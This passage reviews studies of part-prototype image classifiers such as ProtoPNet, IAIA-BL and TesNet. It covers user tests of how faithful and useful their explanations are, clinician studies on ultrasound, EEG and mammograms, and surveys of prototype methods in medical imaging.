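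Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected that HIVE did not present explanations as the networks use them. HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although ProtoPNet decides by adding up those scores. They also considered ratings on a scale unreliable, because people interpret the scale differently. They thought ProtoPNet's rectangles were too broad.

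In their own tests, they outlined only the area the similarity map highlights and replaced the ratings with simple choices. They trained six part-prototype networks on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. One of the networks, SPARROW, is a version of ProtoPNet with extra loss terms that make its prototypes more distinct. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test judged whether a prototype marked a relevant, recognizable part of the subject, and whether it looked like the part of the new photograph that the network had matched to it. In a third test, the workers guessed which class the network had predicted.

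| | Prototypes judged good (%) | Matches judged similar (%) | Network's prediction guessed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | Not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

The last column is weaker evidence that people understand these networks than it appears, because the task was easy. For each photograph, workers saw the ten strongest prototypes, their relative similarity scores and the number of the class each one supported, so they could add up the scores for each class number without looking at the pictures. The test also used only photographs for which those ten prototypes alone gave the same answer as the full network. For ProtoPool on the birds, that was 12 per cent of decisions. ProtoPool also did worst in the guessing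 test, because each of its prototypes can support several classes.

The middle column is more important because the claim "this looks like that" depends on it. For every network, workers judged fewer than half of the matches similar, which agrees with HIVE and with Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Davoodi and colleagues suggested that this happens because a network can classify an image correctly as long as it is closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if the two look quite different. TesNet was about 88 per cent accurate on the seven animal groups with one prototype for each, although its matches there looked very little alike. A short list of prototypes is easier to read, but each prototype then has to match a wider variety of images.

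None of these tests asked whether the network's prediction was right. They answer the objections about presentation but leave HIVE's main result in place.

### Similar photographs instead of heatmaps

Plain nearest neighbours have done better in one comparison. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021) measured how accurately people and an image classifier worked as a team. On everyday objects from ImageNet, teams were about 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone when people saw heatmaps and the classifier's confidence. On dog breeds, teams given the same information were less accurate than the classifier alone. Teams beat the classifier on dog breeds only when people saw the three training photographs nearest to the new one, which brought the teams' accuracy to 82.88 per cent.

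A likely reason is that most people can recognize a teapot but not every breed of terrier. A heatmap only marks part of the dog, while a few photographs show what the breed looks like. This favours explanation by example, but not necessarily the kind built into ProtoPNet, because the neighbours were whole photographs used as a post hoc explanation. They may have helped as reference pictures, in which case it would matter little whether they described the classifier's computation.

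### Ten clinicians and an ultrasound model

HIVE's participants were mostly not experts, and their answers had no real consequences. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a version of ProtoPNet with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. The participants used an ultrasound image of the foetal head to estimate how far along a pregnancy was. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging by eye was unfamiliar to them.

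ProtoPNet predicts classes, so Nicolson and colleagues divided weeks 13 to 42 into 13 ranges, most about two weeks long. They also removed small weights from the last layer. Four prototypes then accounted for an average of 80 per cent of the model's score, up from 42 per cent, which made the explanation short enough to display.

Each clinician judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. In the first stage they saw only the image. The second stage added the model's prediction, and the third added the prototypes and heatmaps. This design separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

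| Information | Average error (days) | Estimates within the model's range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 | 35 |
| Image and prediction | 15.7 | 70 |
| Image, prediction and prototypes | 14.3 | 73 |

The prediction helped a great deal. The further improvement with prototypes was not statistically significant, and practice could explain some of it, because the stages always came in the same order. The effect also varied widely between clinicians. Six improved in the third stage, two of them by 7.1 days, while four got worse, two of them by more than 4 days. Given this spread, the true average effect could be anywhere from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days.

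Nicolson and colleagues also measured over-reliance, which occurs when a clinician moves towards a model estimate that is less accurate than the clinician's own first estimate. Suppose a pregnancy is at 200 days, the clinician first estimates 180 and the model estimates 205. Moving towards 205 counts as appropriate reliance, and ignoring it counts as under-reliance. If the model had estimated 150, moving towards that figure would be over-reliance. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8 per cent of the images with predictions alone and 69.2 per cent with prototypes, and the difference was again not significant.

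With prototypes, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians who copied it would have had a lower error than the group's average in every stage. The study therefore provides little evidence about the more dangerous case, where a model is less accurate than the doctor but its explanation makes it persuasive.

The prototypes did not increase trust. Agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, although with ten people this could be chance. Some comments suggest that the matches were poor, as other studies had found. One clinician could not understand why the explanations included pregnancies at completely different stages, and another wrote that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". A third lost interest and stopped looking at the predictions.

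The clinicians who called the explanations helpful were mostly those whose errors had fallen, so here people's opinions did reflect their performance. But neither experience nor earlier attitudes to AI predicted who would benefit.

Confidence rose slightly in the third stage, but accuracy did not clearly improve. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same pattern in a more general test of AI explanations. Participants' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer. It was 48.8 per cent after they saw an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident.

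### Reading brain recordings with and without AI

A study of brain recordings found a much larger benefit, but it cannot show how much of that benefit came from the prototypes. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a prototype network for electroencephalograms (EEGs) from intensive care patients. The network sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". Its 45 prototypes are whole recordings, and 15 each represent a state between two classes, because real recordings often fall between the textbook patterns.

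In a study by Barnett and colleagues, eight medical professionals, none of them EEG specialists, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. The order was assigned at random, and three of the eight had the AI's help the first time and five the second time. Average accuracy was 47 per cent without the AI and 71 per cent with it, and every participant did better with it, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

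When the AI assisted them, participants saw a bar chart of the network's class probabilities next to a comparable prototype. No condition showed the bar chart alone. In the ultrasound study, which had such a condition, the prediction accounted for most of the gain, and the same may be true here. One participant said the AI had the most trouble finding a comparable EEG. Experts had also largely agreed on these recordings, so the AI may have been more reliable on them than it would be on a hospital ward.

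Barnett and colleagues described the explanations as having perfect fidelity but acknowledged that this applies only to the final steps. A clinician still has to guess how much the height or spacing of the waves contributed to a match.

### Keeping the prototypes on the tumour

A medical prototype can help people only if it shows the disease. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary ProtoPNet on mammograms. It reached high accuracy on held-out images but relied on medically irrelevant regions. A network can easily pick up such accidental clues when it has only a few hundred training images.

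Their network, IAIA-BL, first classifies the margin, or edge, of a breast mass as circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (fuzzy) or spiculated (with thin spikes, a typical sign of cancer). A second layer turns the three margin scores into a probability of malignancy. It is trained separately so that the malignancy labels don't influence how the network judges the margin. A radiologist can disagree with a particular step, for example by objecting that the margin is indistinct and not spiculated. A probability alone would be less useful, since doctors already recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2 per cent chance of being malignant.

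A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images to train the network to focus on that area. During training, the program enlarges each prototype's similarity map to the size of the image and multiplies it by a mask that is 0 in the marked area and 1 elsewhere. This leaves only the similarity outside the marked area, and a new loss term penalizes its size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared values.

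Suppose a map has four values and the radiologist has marked the first two positions. If a spiculated prototype scores 5, 3, 1 and 0 on a spiculated mass, the masked map is 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the penalty is 1. If it scores 1, 0, 5 and 3, the penalty is √(25 + 9), or about 5.8. On a mass with another kind of margin, the prototype should not respond anywhere, so the program penalizes the whole map without a mask. For images without detailed markings, the program uses the rectangle that radiologists had drawn around the lesion, so thirty detailed annotations can supplement a larger number of rectangles, which take less effort to draw.

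IAIA-BL also scores similarity maps differently. ProtoPNet uses the map's highest value, while IAIA-BL averages the top 5 per cent, or 9 of the 196 positions. If one bright speck scores 6 and the next eight positions score 1 each, the result is 6 in ProtoPNet and 1.6 in IAIA-BL. If a stretch of margin scores 4 at nine positions, the result is 4 in both. Averaging reduces the effect of a single accidental match, and each training step adjusts nine patches instead of one.

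The final network has 11 prototypes and classified the margins of 78 test masses with 83 per cent accuracy, no worse than an ordinary network trained on the same data. With so few masses, the true figure could lie between about 75 and 92 per cent. One radiologist supplied the margin labels, so the accuracy measures agreement with that radiologist. Barnett and colleagues also found that the network's explanations highlighted the lesion more often, and healthy tissue less often, than Grad-CAM's explanations of an ordinary network.

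But the penalty acts on the enlarged similarity map, and the tests by Xu-Darme and colleagues showed that such maps can misplace the evidence. The annotations make it more likely that a prototype represents the margin, but confirming this would require a test that alters the surrounding tissue.

### Prototypes in medical imaging by 2026

Prototype methods have spread quickly in medical imaging research, though often for reasons other than explanation. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, found 486 studies published up to 7 November 2026, 129 of them in 2025. Nearly nine in ten concern classification or segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or tumour in a scan.

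In segmentation, a prototype is commonly the average of the features inside a few labelled tumours, much like the class averages of Snell and colleagues. It lets a network learn from very few labelled scans, but people don't look at the prototype itself. Other systems use prototypes to recognize scans that differ from healthy ones, or to let hospitals train a model together by exchanging them instead of patients' images.

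Le and colleagues examined 101 of the studies in detail. Only 26 offered an explanation in the form of a similar case or image region, and only four of those tested whether the explanation was faithful. Researchers who propose new medical prototype methods therefore rarely test the explanations. The counts don't describe routine applications, because Le and colleagues chose classification and segmentation studies that had new designs. They also stress that a faithful explanation may not be clinically useful, so separate studies with clinicians are needed.

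### Why practitioners seldom choose these models

*This looks like what?* reviewed 45 papers from 2019 to 2024 to find out why part-prototype networks remain less popular than opaque networks with post hoc explanations. The most common concern was the prototypes. There are too many, some duplicate each other or show background, and people often can't tell why one matches an image.

Other obstacles are practical. Training has several stages and many settings, and two runs on the same data can produce different prototypes and therefore different explanations. Most of the networks take images about 224 pixels wide, whereas a mammogram has millions of pixels and a microscope slide can have billions. The networks usually assign one label per image, although a patient can have several conditions. Users also lack convenient programs for viewing the explanations.

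This diagnosis is based on limitations that researchers reported in their papers, not on interviews with hospitals or companies that considered these networks and rejected them, so it may leave out reasons such as cost or regulation. Lower accuracy, one of the reasons included, also matters less now because the best recent designs are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks of the same size.

The survey proposes work in five areas, two of them technical. One is making the networks more accurate, for example by using prototypes of different sizes. The other is defining what a prototype should be for each kind of data. For images, "part of an image that a person could name" is too vague for a designer, since a barb, the feather it belongs to and the whole wing all qualify. Text and sensor readings don't have even a vague definition.

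The other three concern the people who use the networks. Experts should be able to add, remove and reweight prototypes, which some of the editing methods already allow. Similarity scores should correspond better to what people see, perhaps through separate prototypes for colour, shape and texture. A language model could instead describe each match in words, but its description would be another post hoc explanation.

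Finally, the survey calls for shared benchmarks and measures. It notes that researchers regard tests with experts on real tasks as the best way to judge an explanation but seldom run them because of the cost. Simpler tests can be inexpensive. One of HIVE's studies, with 50 participants, cost $70, although designing the task and the display took far more effort. Clinicians' time costs more, but the ultrasound study, with only ten clinicians, showed that the same explanation can help one and hinder another.
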